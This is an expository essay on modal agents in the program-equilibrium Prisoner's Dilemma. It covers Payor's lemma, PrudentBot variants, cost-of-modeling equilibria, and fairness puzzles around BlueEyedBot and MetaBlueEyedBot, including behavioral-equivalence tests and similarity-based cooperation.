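The post builds on a result known as Payor's lemma, after James Payor. As *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* presents it, the lemma concerns any statement x for which PA proves

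x ↔ □(□x → x).

PA then proves x, by an easier argument than Löb's. If x has a proof, then so does the weaker statement □x → x, and by the equivalence x is true. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □x → x. PA also proves that this proof exists, which is the right-hand side of the equivalence, and so it proves x.

In a game, this suggests an agent that cooperates when PA proves "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". That agent turned out to be FairBot again. The author's proposal for a Payorian PrudentBot adds a mirror image. Let P be the statement that the agent cooperates, and Q the statement that its opponent does:

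P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ □(□¬P → ¬Q)

The agent cooperates if PA proves both that the opponent would cooperate if the agent provably cooperated, and that the opponent would defect if the agent provably defected. CooperateBot should fail the second requirement, since it always cooperates.

The author worried that this test was still a simulation of the opponent against DefectBot. The worry is justified for rank-0 opponents, which look only at what is provable about the agent's move against them. Assuming a proof that the agent defects puts such an opponent in the same position as facing DefectBot. The two tests differ for opponents that check how the agent plays against third parties because, as another commenter pointed out, the assumed proof covers only this one match. An opponent that checks how the agent treats FairBot would still find the agent's real move, whereas the same check on DefectBot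 would always find defection.

The proposal removes the third party and still checks nearly the same condition. But its formula mentions only the two players' moves against each other, so the agent has rank 0 and, by Theorem 4.10, can't match PrudentBot.

Taken literally, such an agent does far worse. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both P and ¬P, and the two requirements would then imply that the opponent both cooperates and defects, which is a contradiction. A PA proof of both requirements would therefore give a PA proof that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no such proof exists unless PA is inconsistent. So the agent never finds a proof of both requirements, and it defects against everyone, including its own copies. The author later noticed part of this problem, remarking that the match with FairBot "seems fatal", and took it as a clue to why the original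 PrudentBot needs PA+1.

The obvious repair, moving the second search to PA+1 as PrudentBot does, makes the agent cooperate with FairBot but also with CooperateBot. PA can never prove that this agent defects, because it would have to prove that a search for a proof fails, and PA+1 can prove that PA never proves the defection. The requirement "if I provably defect, you defect" therefore holds for every opponent, because its condition is never met. That leaves only the first requirement, so the repaired agent is just FairBot.

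This also answers the complaint that DefectBot is an arbitrary choice. If an agent defects only when its search for a proof fails, PA can't prove that it defects, so the agent gets no information by checking how others would respond to such a proof. PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent treats some program whose defection PA can prove, and DefectBot is the simplest, since the proof takes one line.

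The commenter who made the complaint proposed a different replacement, SharkBot, which requires only a *possibility* that the opponent would answer provable defection with defection. In provability logic, a statement is "possible" if PA doesn't prove its negation, and this can hold only if PA is consistent. PA therefore can't prove that SharkBot cooperates with anyone, so FairBot defects against it, although the commenter was fairly sure that the two would cooperate. Another commenter suggested replacing the DefectBot test with the condition that the opponent "doesn't cooperate with every bot". That is less arbitrary, but it involves every possible third party instead of one.

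### When looking further has a price

So far, programs have consulted third parties without a penalty. In *Prisoners' Dilemma with Costs to Modeling*, Garrabrant subtracts a small amount ε from a program's payoff for each level of depth in its reasoning. A program's depth is the number of nested boxes in its rule or the depth of the deepest program it consults, whichever is greater. CooperateBot and DefectBot have depth 0, FairBot has depth 1 and PrudentBot has depth 2. The payoffs before this deduction are still 3, 2, 1 and 0.

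Even a tiny charge upsets cooperation between FairBots. If your opponent is certain to be FairBot, you do best by entering CooperateBot, which gets the same cooperation without paying. But if your opponent is certain to be CooperateBot, you do best with DefectBot. Among the four programs, the only equilibrium in which each player settles on one program is DefectBot against DefectBot. (An equilibrium is a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.)

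Players can also choose at random, and then a much better equilibrium appears. Each player enters CooperateBot with probability ε, PrudentBot with probability ε/2 and FairBot the rest of the time. Against this mixture, the average scores are:

| Program entered | Average score after costs | With ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 − ε | 1.9 |
| FairBot | 2 − ε | 1.9 |
| PrudentBot | 2 − ε | 1.9 |
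| DefectBot | 1 + 2ε | 1.2 |

In this equilibrium, every agent gets the same average payoff as a FairBot playing another FairBot. CooperateBot avoids the penalty for checking its opponent, but loses the same amount on average to the occasional PrudentBot. PrudentBot takes a penalty for an extra level, but makes it up by exploiting CooperateBot. The equilibrium holds as long as ε is at most 1/3, since above that DefectBot would do better.

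Garrabrant also asks whether some other modal agent could do better against this mixture. PrudentBot already gets the best possible score against all three programs, so a better agent would have to match that score at depth 1, cooperating with FairBot and defecting against CooperateBot. No depth-1 agent can do both, even though depth 1 allows an agent to consider how its opponent plays against DefectBot.

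An agent could cooperate only if PA proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, but PA can't prove that of FairBot. It could instead cooperate unless PA proves that the opponent *cooperates* with DefectBot. FairBot would pass this test, but the agent's cooperation would then depend on PA failing to prove something. PA can't prove such a failure, so FairBot would find no proof that the agent cooperates, and would defect. An agent therefore needs a second level of depth as well as a third party.

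The good equilibrium is not stable when populations of programs grow according to their scores. In Garrabrant's simulations, a small disturbance slowly grows into a long cycle. The population is nearly all FairBots for most of the cycle. When CooperateBots become common enough for PrudentBots to exploit, the PrudentBots spread and then give way to FairBots again. DefectBots stay rare. The simulations include only four programs, and Garrabrant has not proved that larger populations would behave the same way.

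The model also shows how much the ban lowers payoffs. If only rank-0 agents may enter, PrudentBot is excluded, and the same calculation gives another equilibrium, with DefectBot at probability ε, FairBot at 1/2 and CooperateBot at 1/2 − ε. Each player now averages 2 − 2ε, or 1.8 instead of 1.9 when ε is 0.1. By Theorem 4.10, no other rank-0 agent does better against this mixture, because any that gets FairBot's cooperation must also cooperate with CooperateBot. DefectBot exploits CooperateBots, as PrudentBot did, but it also defects against FairBots, which would have cooperated with it if it had cooperated with them.

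Under a total ban, then, an agent loses only one point per match with CooperateBot in the simple tournament, and ε per match in Garrabrant's model. But modal agents can no longer reach mutual cooperation with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Explobot can still exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with its own copies, but only by giving up cooperation with FairBot. The ban also wouldn't keep out the most obvious favouritism. It would exclude MetaBlueEyedBot, which bases its move on how its opponent would treat BlueEyedBot, but BlueEyedBot itself could still enter because it checks only its opponent's eye colour in the current game.

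## Why is a dilemma against BlueEyedBot unfair?

BlueEyedBot attempts Löbian cooperation only with opponents that have blue eyes. Programs have no eyes, so suppose a program counts as blue-eyed if its code contains the comment "blue eyes" and as brown-eyed if it doesn't. A computer skips comments when it runs a program, so adding one leaves every instruction unchanged. orthonormal describes BlueEyedBot only in words, but with BEB as its abbreviation, its rule could be:

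BEB(X) = C ↔ Blue(X) ∧ □[X(BEB) = C]

BlueEyedBot cooperates if its opponent is blue-eyed and PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. The eye-colour condition makes the dilemma unfair. The other condition is FairBot's entire rule, so no opponent can exploit BlueEyedBot unless PA proves something false.

### What blue eyes are worth

PA can prove whether any program is blue-eyed, since this takes only a search through the program's text. Against a blue-eyed opponent, BlueEyedBot's first condition is therefore provably met, and it acts like FairBot. If that opponent is a blue-eyed FairBot, each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate. Against a brown-eyed opponent, PA proves that BlueEyedBot defects. A brown-eyed FairBot then finds no proof that BlueEyedBot cooperates, so it defects too.

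Each cell shows what the opponent earns against BlueEyedBot:

| Opponent | Blue-eyed version | Brown-eyed version |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 1 |

Eye colour makes no difference to DefectBot's score, because BlueEyedBot never cooperates with a defector. The brown-eyed FairBot and PrudentBot each score one point less than their blue-eyed versions, but you could attribute this to their moves, since the brown-eyed versions defect and the blue-eyed versions cooperate. That explanation doesn't work for CooperateBot, because both of its versions cooperate.

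BlueEyedBot can even fall foul of its own rule. If its code lacks the comment, two copies of it defect against each other.

If you were entering a tournament, you could add the comment to your program. But a BrownEyedBot with the opposite preference might also enter, and no program can both contain the comment and lack it. The comment also stands in for traits that an agent can't change, such as eye colour for most people.

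### A test for discrimination

Barasz and colleagues give two definitions that separate BlueEyedBot from programs like FairBot:

- Two agents X and Y are *behaviorally equivalent* if, for every agent Z, PA proves that X cooperates with Z exactly when Y does.
- An agent X is *behavioral* if, for every pair of behaviorally equivalent agents Y and Z, PA proves that X cooperates with Y exactly when it cooperates with Z.

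The two CooperateBots are behaviorally equivalent, because PA proves that both cooperate with everyone. PA also proves that BlueEyedBot cooperates with the blue-eyed one and defects against the brown-eyed one, so BlueEyedBot is not a behavioral agent. All modal agents, including FairBot and PrudentBot, are behavioral agents.

Under these definitions, two programs are behaviorally equivalent only if PA proves that they make the same moves. Assuming that PA is consistent, an agent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. But PA can't prove that this agent always defects, so the two are not behaviorally equivalent, and a behavioral agent may treat them differently. For example, an agent that cooperates whenever PA proves that its opponent defects would cooperate with DefectBot but not with the other program. This seems a reasonable allowance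 for agents that can predict only by finding proofs.

The first definition is harder to apply to programs that refer to themselves. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot's own code, and the blue-eyed and brown-eyed versions have different code. Because "every agent" in the definition includes BlueEyedBot, and the two FairBots make different moves against it, they are not behaviorally equivalent. Treating them differently would therefore not by itself make BlueEyedBot fail the test. But BlueEyedBot's own favouritism causes the difference in their moves, so the definition partly assumes the discrimination it is meant to detect. BlueEyedBot still fails because it treats blue-eyed and brown-eyed CooperateBots differently.

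Filan raised a similar difficulty on AXRP about programs that cooperate only with their own copies. He suggested a recursive definition that would start from one simple impartial program and compare other programs only by how they act towards impartial ones. Neither he nor Oesterheld worked out the definition in the interview.

### Programs that cooperate only with their copies

CliqueBot also discriminates by text, but with better reason. Two programs with the same text will do the same thing when given the same input, so CliqueBot can predict how an exact match will act. The comment "blue eyes", which BlueEyedBot looks for, is not evidence of how a program will act.

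Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered CliqueBot in 2004 and used it to introduce *program equilibrium*, a set of programs, one per player, in which no player can do better by submitting a different program. Two CliqueBots are an example, because a player who switches to any other program loses the opponent's cooperation.

According to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Tennenholtz also proved that text comparison can support mutual cooperation and any other feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could get if the others did their best to punish them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, that minimum is 1. On AXRP, Oesterheld gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. The first player averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first player still has no reason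 to submit a different program, because the other program would then defect and hold them to at most 1.

These equilibria depend on both players submitting exactly the programs they agreed on. Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program is enough to stop two CliqueBots from cooperating. Writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" also stops them. People who can talk beforehand may be able to agree on one text, but people who write complicated programs independently are unlikely to write the same one. Barasz and colleagues consider giving CliqueBot a list of acceptable programs, but object that someone would have to do all the reasoning about which programs to trust before the game began.

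A looser comparison of code may be less brittle. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with agents generated by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The researchers told the agents to analyse the opponent's code with tools such as string matching and keyword searches. After rounds of mutual cooperation, the agents cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But they could also see the full history of play, so they may have been responding to past cooperation more than to similar code.

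CliqueBot fails the behavioral test because it cooperates with its own copy but defects against a program that has different text and makes the same move as CliqueBot against every opponent. One such program is a wrapper that passes its opponent's code to the original CliqueBot and returns CliqueBot's move. The wrapper cooperates with CliqueBot and earns 0. Two CliqueBots that differ by a space don't show this failure. They are not behaviorally equivalent, because each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's.

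### An opponent that cooperates with everyone but you

If opponents may reward or punish any feature of a program's code, no program can be the best choice against all of them. Barasz and colleagues prove this by showing that for any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

Suppose you enter a program X, and your opponent defects only against the exact text of X. You earn at most 1. If you had entered DefectBot instead, or DefectBot with an added comment if X is already DefectBot, the opponent would have cooperated and you would have earned 3. So whatever X is, some other program would score at least two points more against this opponent. Switching to that program doesn't solve the problem, because another possible opponent defects only against the new program.

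An opponent can single out a decision theory in the same way, as Yudkowsky's Predictor does when it penalises followers of theory Q. On AXRP, Filan says he would like to be able to claim that a theory does well in all fair scenarios, but knows of no agreed definition of fairness. Oesterheld thinks most people would at least agree that the outcome should depend on your behaviour, though he doubts this condition is enough.

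The behavioural test excludes the opponent that singles out X, because that opponent defects against X but cooperates with a wrapper around X that makes the same moves. The test excludes BlueEyedBot for the same reason, although BlueEyedBot penalises a whole class of programs rather than just one.

### Text matching in tournaments

Programmers have often used text checks when writing actual entries. Many entrants in the Manifold tournament relied on them, and the rules left little room for deeper analysis. Filan explains on AXRP that entrants wrote JavaScript programs under a strict character limit, and that the organisers disqualified any program that ran for too long. Some people still wrote clever programs.

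The rules also rewarded a more deliberate kind of favouritism. Each person could submit up to three programs, and there was a betting market on which program would win. Filan realised only afterwards that he should have entered two programs that cooperated with his third and defected against everyone else's, and then bet on the third. The two helpers would have served his interests well, even though they would have been as unfair as BlueEyedBot.

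Oesterheld remembers an earlier tournament, in about 2014, in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As he recalls, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. He calls the dynamics "a little bit kind of nonsense", because the checks had little to do with the strategic situation.

A label that anyone can copy can't sustain cooperation by itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a game in which each player submits a tag from 1 to 100 and a policy for responding to the other player's tag. Your opponent sees your tag but not your policy. Once you have picked a tag, changing your policy has no effect on your opponent's move, and defecting earns you one more point than cooperating. Both players therefore always defect in every equilibrium.

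Tags can still matter in evolving populations. In simulations that Oesterheld and colleagues review, individuals with one tag may happen to cooperate with each other and spread. Defectors with the same tag eventually take over, so cooperation survives only if new cooperative tags keep appearing before that happens.

BlueEyedBot doesn't have this weakness, because it requires a proof of cooperation as well as the comment, so a blue-eyed DefectBot gets nothing from it. Two blue-eyed BlueEyedBots form a program equilibrium, because each earns 2 from the other and no program can earn more than 2 against an unexploitable opponent. But FairBot has the same protection without checking eye colour. The colour check lets BlueEyedBot exploit brown-eyed CooperateBots, but it loses cooperation with brown-eyed FairBots and PrudentBots. PrudentBot exploits CooperateBots and cooperates with FairBots, whatever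 their eye colour.

### Cooperating with agents like yourself

Similarity-based cooperation is harder to classify. Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that each choose a move based on a single number, which measures how different the two players' policies are. The agents can't read each other's code.

In their simplest example, each player picks a threshold and then receives a number, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. A player cooperates if their number is no higher than their threshold. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first player cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

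If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and both players always cooperate. If you lower yours to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so you defect 20% of the time and your opponent defects 10% of the time. With the payoffs used here, you gain 1 each time you defect and lose 2 each time your opponent defects. You therefore gain 0.2 and lose 0.2, which leaves you no better off. If your opponent's cooperation were worth more than 2 to you, you would be worse off. Raising your threshold to 1.1 doesn't help either, because you would still always cooperate while your opponent defected 10% of the time.

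Now suppose you raise your threshold to 2 while your opponent's stays at 1. You each see a number between 1 and 2, so you still always cooperate, but your opponent's number is above its threshold, so it defects and you earn 0. With a threshold of 1, you would have made the same move and earned 2. This is the same gap as between the two CooperateBots that face BlueEyedBot.

Unlike a comment, however, a threshold affects behaviour. If the number were 1.5, a player with a threshold of 1 would defect and a player with a threshold of 2 would cooperate. The opponent is therefore responding to what you would do in other circumstances, as PrudentBot does when it checks how you would play against DefectBot. In both cases you lose points for being too ready to cooperate. A rule that let payoffs depend only on your present move would exclude both, but the looser definition of fairness, which lets payoffs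 depend on policies, would allow them.

Whether the agents respond to behaviour or to a trait depends on how the number is calculated. The general definition allows any calculation, so the number could in principle encode eye colour. It could also be the result of an identity check that gives 0 for one particular pair of policies and 1 for any other pair. Oesterheld and colleagues use a check like this to prove that similarity can support the same range of outcomes as full access to source code, including outcomes that favour one player. They also count CliqueBot as a similarity-based program.

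Their experiments with neural networks use a measure that is closer to behaviour: the average distance between the two networks' outputs over a range of inputs, plus noise. Two networks with different internal weights but identical outputs would therefore get the same reading against any third network. The networks played a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. The researchers trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, then let pairs of networks adapt to each other. In 26 of 28 runs the pairs settled on partial cooperation, and the average score across all runs was about −2.77. Without the initial training, the networks generally ended up defecting.

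Oesterheld and colleagues also imagine agents that learn they are similar by seeing that the same code base produced both their policies. A shared origin may be good evidence of how an opponent will act, much as identical text is for CliqueBot. But an agent that cooperated only on this evidence would defect against an opponent from another code base, even one with exactly the same policy.

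## How does MetaBlueEyedBot carry unfairness from one dilemma into another?

MetaBlueEyedBot predicts how its opponent would act against BlueEyedBot, which cooperates only with programs that contain the comment "blue eyes" and provably cooperate back. MetaBlueEyedBot never searches its opponent's code for that comment, but a brown-eyed FairBot still scores less against it than a blue-eyed one, because eye colour has already affected the behaviour that MetaBlueEyedBot predicts.

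### The same form as PrudentBot's rule

In orthonormal's description, MetaBlueEyedBot attempts Löbian cooperation only with agents that predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot. If "predictably" means "provably in PA", and MBEB stands for the program's name, its rule could be:

MBEB(X) = C ↔ □[X(MBEB) = C] ∧ □[X(BEB) = C]

PrudentBot's rule, for comparison, is:

PB(X) = C ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D])

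MetaBlueEyedBot and PrudentBot both start with FairBot's condition, so neither can be exploited. Both also test how the opponent treats a third agent. PrudentBot requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot, while MetaBlueEyedBot requires the opponent to cooperate with BlueEyedBot.

The rules also use different proof systems, for reasons unrelated to fairness. PrudentBot needs PA+1 because PA can't prove that a program like FairBot ever defects. MetaBlueEyedBot looks only for proofs of cooperation, which PA can prove through Löb's theorem.

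### Eight programs, two matches each

orthonormal doesn't work through any matches, so the scores below are worked out here from the two rules. Each program plays BlueEyedBot once and MetaBlueEyedBot once.

| Program | Eyes | Score against BlueEyedBot | Score against MetaBlueEyedBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Blue | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| CooperateBot | Brown | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Blue | 1 | 1 | 2 |
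| DefectBot | Brown | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| FairBot | Blue | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| FairBot | Brown | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | Blue | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| PrudentBot | Brown | 1 | 1 | 2 |

PA proves that the blue-eyed FairBot cooperates with BlueEyedBot, so this FairBot passes the third-party test. The test then no longer affects MetaBlueEyedBot's decision, just as PrudentBot's test doesn't in its match with FairBot. The same Löbian circle makes MetaBlueEyedBot and the blue-eyed FairBot cooperate with each other.

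For the brown-eyed FairBot, PA proves that BlueEyedBot defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and such a proof could now exist only if PA were inconsistent. So PA proves

[FB(BEB) = C] ↔ □⊥.

If PA proves only truths, it doesn't prove its own inconsistency, so it doesn't prove that this FairBot cooperates with BlueEyedBot. The FairBot fails the test, so MetaBlueEyedBot defects. FairBot finds no proof that MetaBlueEyedBot cooperates, so it defects too.

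PrudentBot gets the same results as FairBot. BlueEyedBot and MetaBlueEyedBot don't cooperate without a proof that their opponent does, so PA+1 proves that both defect against DefectBot. Both therefore pass PrudentBot's third-party test, and PrudentBot then acts towards them as FairBot would.

BlueEyedBot exploits the brown-eyed CooperateBot, leaving it with 0. MetaBlueEyedBot then cooperates with CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with BlueEyedBot. CooperateBot's total of 2 equals the brown-eyed FairBot's, but FairBot defects in both dilemmas and earns 1 in each.

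A program's eye colour determines whether BlueEyedBot would cooperate with it. FairBot and PrudentBot base their response to BlueEyedBot on that prediction, and MetaBlueEyedBot bases its own move on their predicted response. CooperateBot and DefectBot don't respond to their opponents, so MetaBlueEyedBot treats the blue-eyed and brown-eyed versions of each alike. Among these eight programs, only the brown-eyed FairBot and PrudentBot lose points to MetaBlueEyedBot for their eye colour, because they refuse to cooperate with an opponent that would defect against them.

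References can have a similar effect. Suppose a landlord lets flats only to people with a good reference from one particular previous landlord, who rented only to blue-eyed tenants. The new landlord's tenants will all have blue eyes, even if the new landlord doesn't care about eye colour and never meets the applicants.

MetaBlueEyedBot can also fail its own test. Two copies of MetaBlueEyedBot cooperate only if PA proves that MetaBlueEyedBot cooperates with BlueEyedBot, which requires both programs to contain the comment. If MetaBlueEyedBot lacks the comment, BlueEyedBot defects against it. If BlueEyedBot lacks the comment, it defects against copies of itself and so fails MetaBlueEyedBot's third-party test.

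### Changing the third party

Replacing only BlueEyedBot with FairBot in MetaBlueEyedBot's rule shows that the third party causes the bias. The new program cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with both it and FairBot. CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot meet this condition and earn 2 from the new program, whatever their eye colour, while both versions of DefectBot earn 1. Eye colour no longer affects the result, although the program still bases its move on a match that it isn't playing.

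The reverse change, replacing DefectBot with BlueEyedBot in PrudentBot's rule, makes PrudentBot unfair. The new program cooperates only with opponents that PA+1 proves would defect against BlueEyedBot. The brown-eyed FairBot passes this test and earns 2, because PA+1 rules out the inconsistency that would make it cooperate. The blue-eyed FairBot cooperates with BlueEyedBot, so it fails and earns 1.

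The important difference between PrudentBot and MetaBlueEyedBot is which program they use to test opponents, not whether they look for defection or cooperation. A test that uses BlueEyedBot favours one eye colour whichever move it looks for, because BlueEyedBot treats the two FairBots differently. DefectBot treats every opponent the same, so a difference in how two programs respond to it must come from the programs themselves.

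### Passing the test that BlueEyedBot fails

BlueEyedBot fails the behavioral test because it treats the two CooperateBots differently, although PA proves that they always make the same moves. MetaBlueEyedBot cooperates with both.

MetaBlueEyedBot passes the behavioral test for every pair of opponents. Barasz and colleagues prove that all modal agents pass this test, and their argument also works for MetaBlueEyedBot, although they don't discuss that agent. Let Y and Z be any two behaviorally equivalent agents.

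1. PA ⊢ [Y(MBEB) = C] ↔ [Z(MBEB) = C]. Behaviorally equivalent agents provably make the same move against every agent, and MetaBlueEyedBot is one of those agents.
2. PA ⊢ [Y(BEB) = C] ↔ [Z(BEB) = C]. The same holds for BlueEyedBot.
3. PA ⊢ □[Y(MBEB) = C] ↔ □[Z(MBEB) = C], and PA ⊢ □[Y(BEB) = C] ↔ □[Z(BEB) = C]. Statements that PA proves equivalent can replace each other inside a box.
4. PA ⊢ [MBEB(Y) = C] ↔ [MBEB(Z) = C]. By line 3, both halves of MetaBlueEyedBot's rule come out the same for Y and Z.

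Line 2 only requires BlueEyedBot to be an agent. BlueEyedBot can be arbitrarily prejudiced, because the definition of behavioral equivalence covers moves against *every* agent, including prejudiced ones. The behavioral test therefore can't detect bias that comes from a third party.

The blue-eyed and brown-eyed FairBots don't contradict this proof. They make different moves against BlueEyedBot, so they aren't behaviorally equivalent, and the test allows MetaBlueEyedBot to treat them differently. The test doesn't account for BlueEyedBot's own discrimination, which is why their moves differ.

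A footnote in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes another game whose rules mention only actions but still put one kind of agent at a disadvantage. Fiona follows functional decision theory, which roughly means she chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes any player who makes the same choice as the copy. Fiona always loses because her copy runs the same procedure, while agents who follow other theories might win.

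As with MetaBlueEyedBot, the bias comes from which other agent the rule uses for comparison. The paper calls the game intuitively unfair to Fiona and suggests comparing her score with those of other agents when each must act differently from a copy of itself. It doesn't give a general way to turn a game unfair to one theory into a matching game unfair to another.

### More steps from eye colour

A third program could cooperate only with opponents that provably cooperate both with it and with MetaBlueEyedBot. A fourth could apply the same test with the third program in place of MetaBlueEyedBot, and so on, with each program one step further from the check for blue eyes.

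FairBot faces the same unfairness at every step. The brown-eyed FairBot defects against MetaBlueEyedBot, so the third program defects against the brown-eyed FairBot, which defects in return. The fourth program then defects for the same reason. The blue-eyed FairBot passes every test and earns 2 each time.

Suppose a tournament contains BlueEyedBot and nine programs from this series, starting with MetaBlueEyedBot. One match against each gives these totals:

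| Program | Score against BlueEyedBot | Score against the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-eyed FairBot | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Brown-eyed FairBot | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Brown-eyed CooperateBot | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The brown-eyed FairBot loses a point against each of the ten opponents, although only one of them checks eye colour. CooperateBot loses points only against BlueEyedBot and ends up with more points than the brown-eyed FairBot. The longer the series, the more a brown-eyed program gains by letting BlueEyedBot exploit it.

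### Couldn't anyone cooperate with BlueEyedBot?

CooperateBot's success suggests an objection to calling MetaBlueEyedBot unfair. The objection and the reply below are this report's own and don't come from orthonormal's post.

MetaBlueEyedBot's move depends only on what PA can prove about two of its opponent's moves, one against MetaBlueEyedBot and one against BlueEyedBot. Any program can cooperate in both cases, whatever its eye colour. A brown-eyed FairBot needs only one extra line of code, which makes it cooperate with BlueEyedBot, and it still treats everyone else as an ordinary FairBot would. MetaBlueEyedBot then cooperates with this modified FairBot, which earns 2, the same as a blue-eyed FairBot.

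A program's policy includes how it would play against BlueEyedBot, so any two agents with the same provable policy get the same payoff against MetaBlueEyedBot. Yudkowsky allows a fair problem's payoffs to depend on policies and rules out only payoffs that depend *directly* on an agent's algorithm. Eye colour affects MetaBlueEyedBot's move only indirectly, by changing how some programs would act against BlueEyedBot, so the dilemma against MetaBlueEyedBot is fair under Yudkowsky's wording.

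The objection is even harder to answer if BlueEyedBot isn't in the tournament. The extra line then never runs, so a brown-eyed program gains a point from MetaBlueEyedBot and loses nothing. PrudentBot's defenders can't dismiss the match with BlueEyedBot as imaginary, because PrudentBot also checks how its opponent would play against DefectBot, whether or not DefectBot is in the tournament.

A narrower definition of fairness could avoid the objection. *Functional Decision Theory* informally calls a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in "the dilemma at hand". That rules out MetaBlueEyedBot, but it also rules out PrudentBot, because both bots' moves depend on behaviour in another dilemma.

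### The price of cooperating with BlueEyedBot

The reply is that adopting the policy costs brown-eyed programs something that it doesn't cost blue-eyed ones. A program can cooperate or defect against each of the two opponents, which gives four possible policies. If PA can prove whichever moves are cooperative, the scores are:

| Policy | Blue-eyed program | Brown-eyed program |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with both | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
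| Cooperate with BlueEyedBot only | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Cooperate with MetaBlueEyedBot only | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Defect against both | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The first number in each sum is the score against BlueEyedBot, and the second is the score against MetaBlueEyedBot. The second numbers match in every row, consistent with the objection. But a blue-eyed program that cooperates with BlueEyedBot earns 2 instead of 1, while a brown-eyed program that does so earns 0 instead of 1. MetaBlueEyedBot therefore requires blue-eyed programs to do what already benefits them and brown-eyed programs to let BlueEyedBot exploit them.

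A brown-eyed program can earn at most 2 under any policy, and the ordinary brown-eyed FairBot already earns that, so its low score isn't the result of a bad choice. The blue-eyed FairBot earns 4 with exactly the same decision rule.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, similarly distinguishes doing well because of your decisions from doing well because of your opportunities. In his example, Bluecomb, you can take just an opaque box, or take it and a transparent box containing $1,000. The day before, a highly reliable observer looked at you and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you seemed to have blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box each month and usually leaves with $1,000,000. Green has green eyes, takes both and usually leaves with $1,000.

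Blue would have made an extra $1,000 each month by taking both boxes, while Green could not have done better. Wells concludes that Green is poor but rational, and that Blue is rich despite bad decisions. By the same reasoning, the brown-eyed FairBot's total of 2 reflects a lack of opportunity and is not evidence against its way of deciding.

But Wells also uses Bluecomb to argue that Newcomb's Problem gives agents unequal opportunities, which is the opposite of orthonormal's verdict. For Wells, an agent's opportunities depend on circumstances that its present action can't affect, and the Predictor has filled the box or left it empty before the agent acts. By that standard, among programs that read each other's code, PrudentBot would also give unequal opportunities, because nothing CooperateBot does during the match can change what PrudentBot has read. Bluecomb supports the reply only if you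 count a program's policy as its own choice and treat eye colour as a circumstance it can't change.

### Two meanings of "the same policy"

Yudkowsky's definition can support both the objection and the reply because they describe an agent's situation differently. If you describe the situation by naming the opponent, the two FairBots have different policies, because the blue-eyed one cooperates with BlueEyedBot and the brown-eyed one defects. MetaBlueEyedBot then rewards a difference in policy. If you describe the situation by what the opponent provably does, both FairBots have the same policy of cooperating with those who provably cooperate with them, yet MetaBlueEyedBot gives them different payoffs.

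The second description seems better for judging how well an agent decides. FairBot's rule never mentions BlueEyedBot. The brown-eyed FairBot defects against BlueEyedBot because BlueEyedBot's rule makes cooperation impossible. A blue-eyed FairBot would also defect against any opponent that provably defected against it.

This description still allows PrudentBot's test. CooperateBot and FairBot both face a certain defector when they play DefectBot, so when CooperateBot cooperates and FairBot defects, their moves show that they decide differently. MetaBlueEyedBot instead compares a blue-eyed FairBot facing a conditional cooperator with a brown-eyed FairBot facing a certain defector. The two FairBots decide in the same way, and their moves differ only because their opponents behave differently.

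A game can reward an agent for making a losing move in another dilemma and still offer everyone the same terms. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. If the Predictor in that problem is perfect, anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, so the mind reader's reward requires the same $999,000 sacrifice from every agent who would otherwise take only box B. The paper accepts that no decision theory is safe from games like this, and says that doing badly in them hardly shows which theory is better for making decisions. MetaBlueEyedBot also rewards brown-eyed programs for making a losing move elsewhere, but it has the additional problem that the sacrifice it requires depends on eye colour.

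### When BlueEyedBot rarely plays

How much brown-eyed programs lose depends on how often they meet BlueEyedBot. Suppose a program plays 100 matches, 10 of them against BlueEyedBot and 90 against MetaBlueEyedBot. A blue-eyed program can earn 200 points by cooperating every time. A brown-eyed program that cooperates every time earns 180, and one that always defects earns 100. A brown-eyed program now does much better by letting BlueEyedBot exploit it, but it still finishes at least 20 points behind the blue-eyed program.

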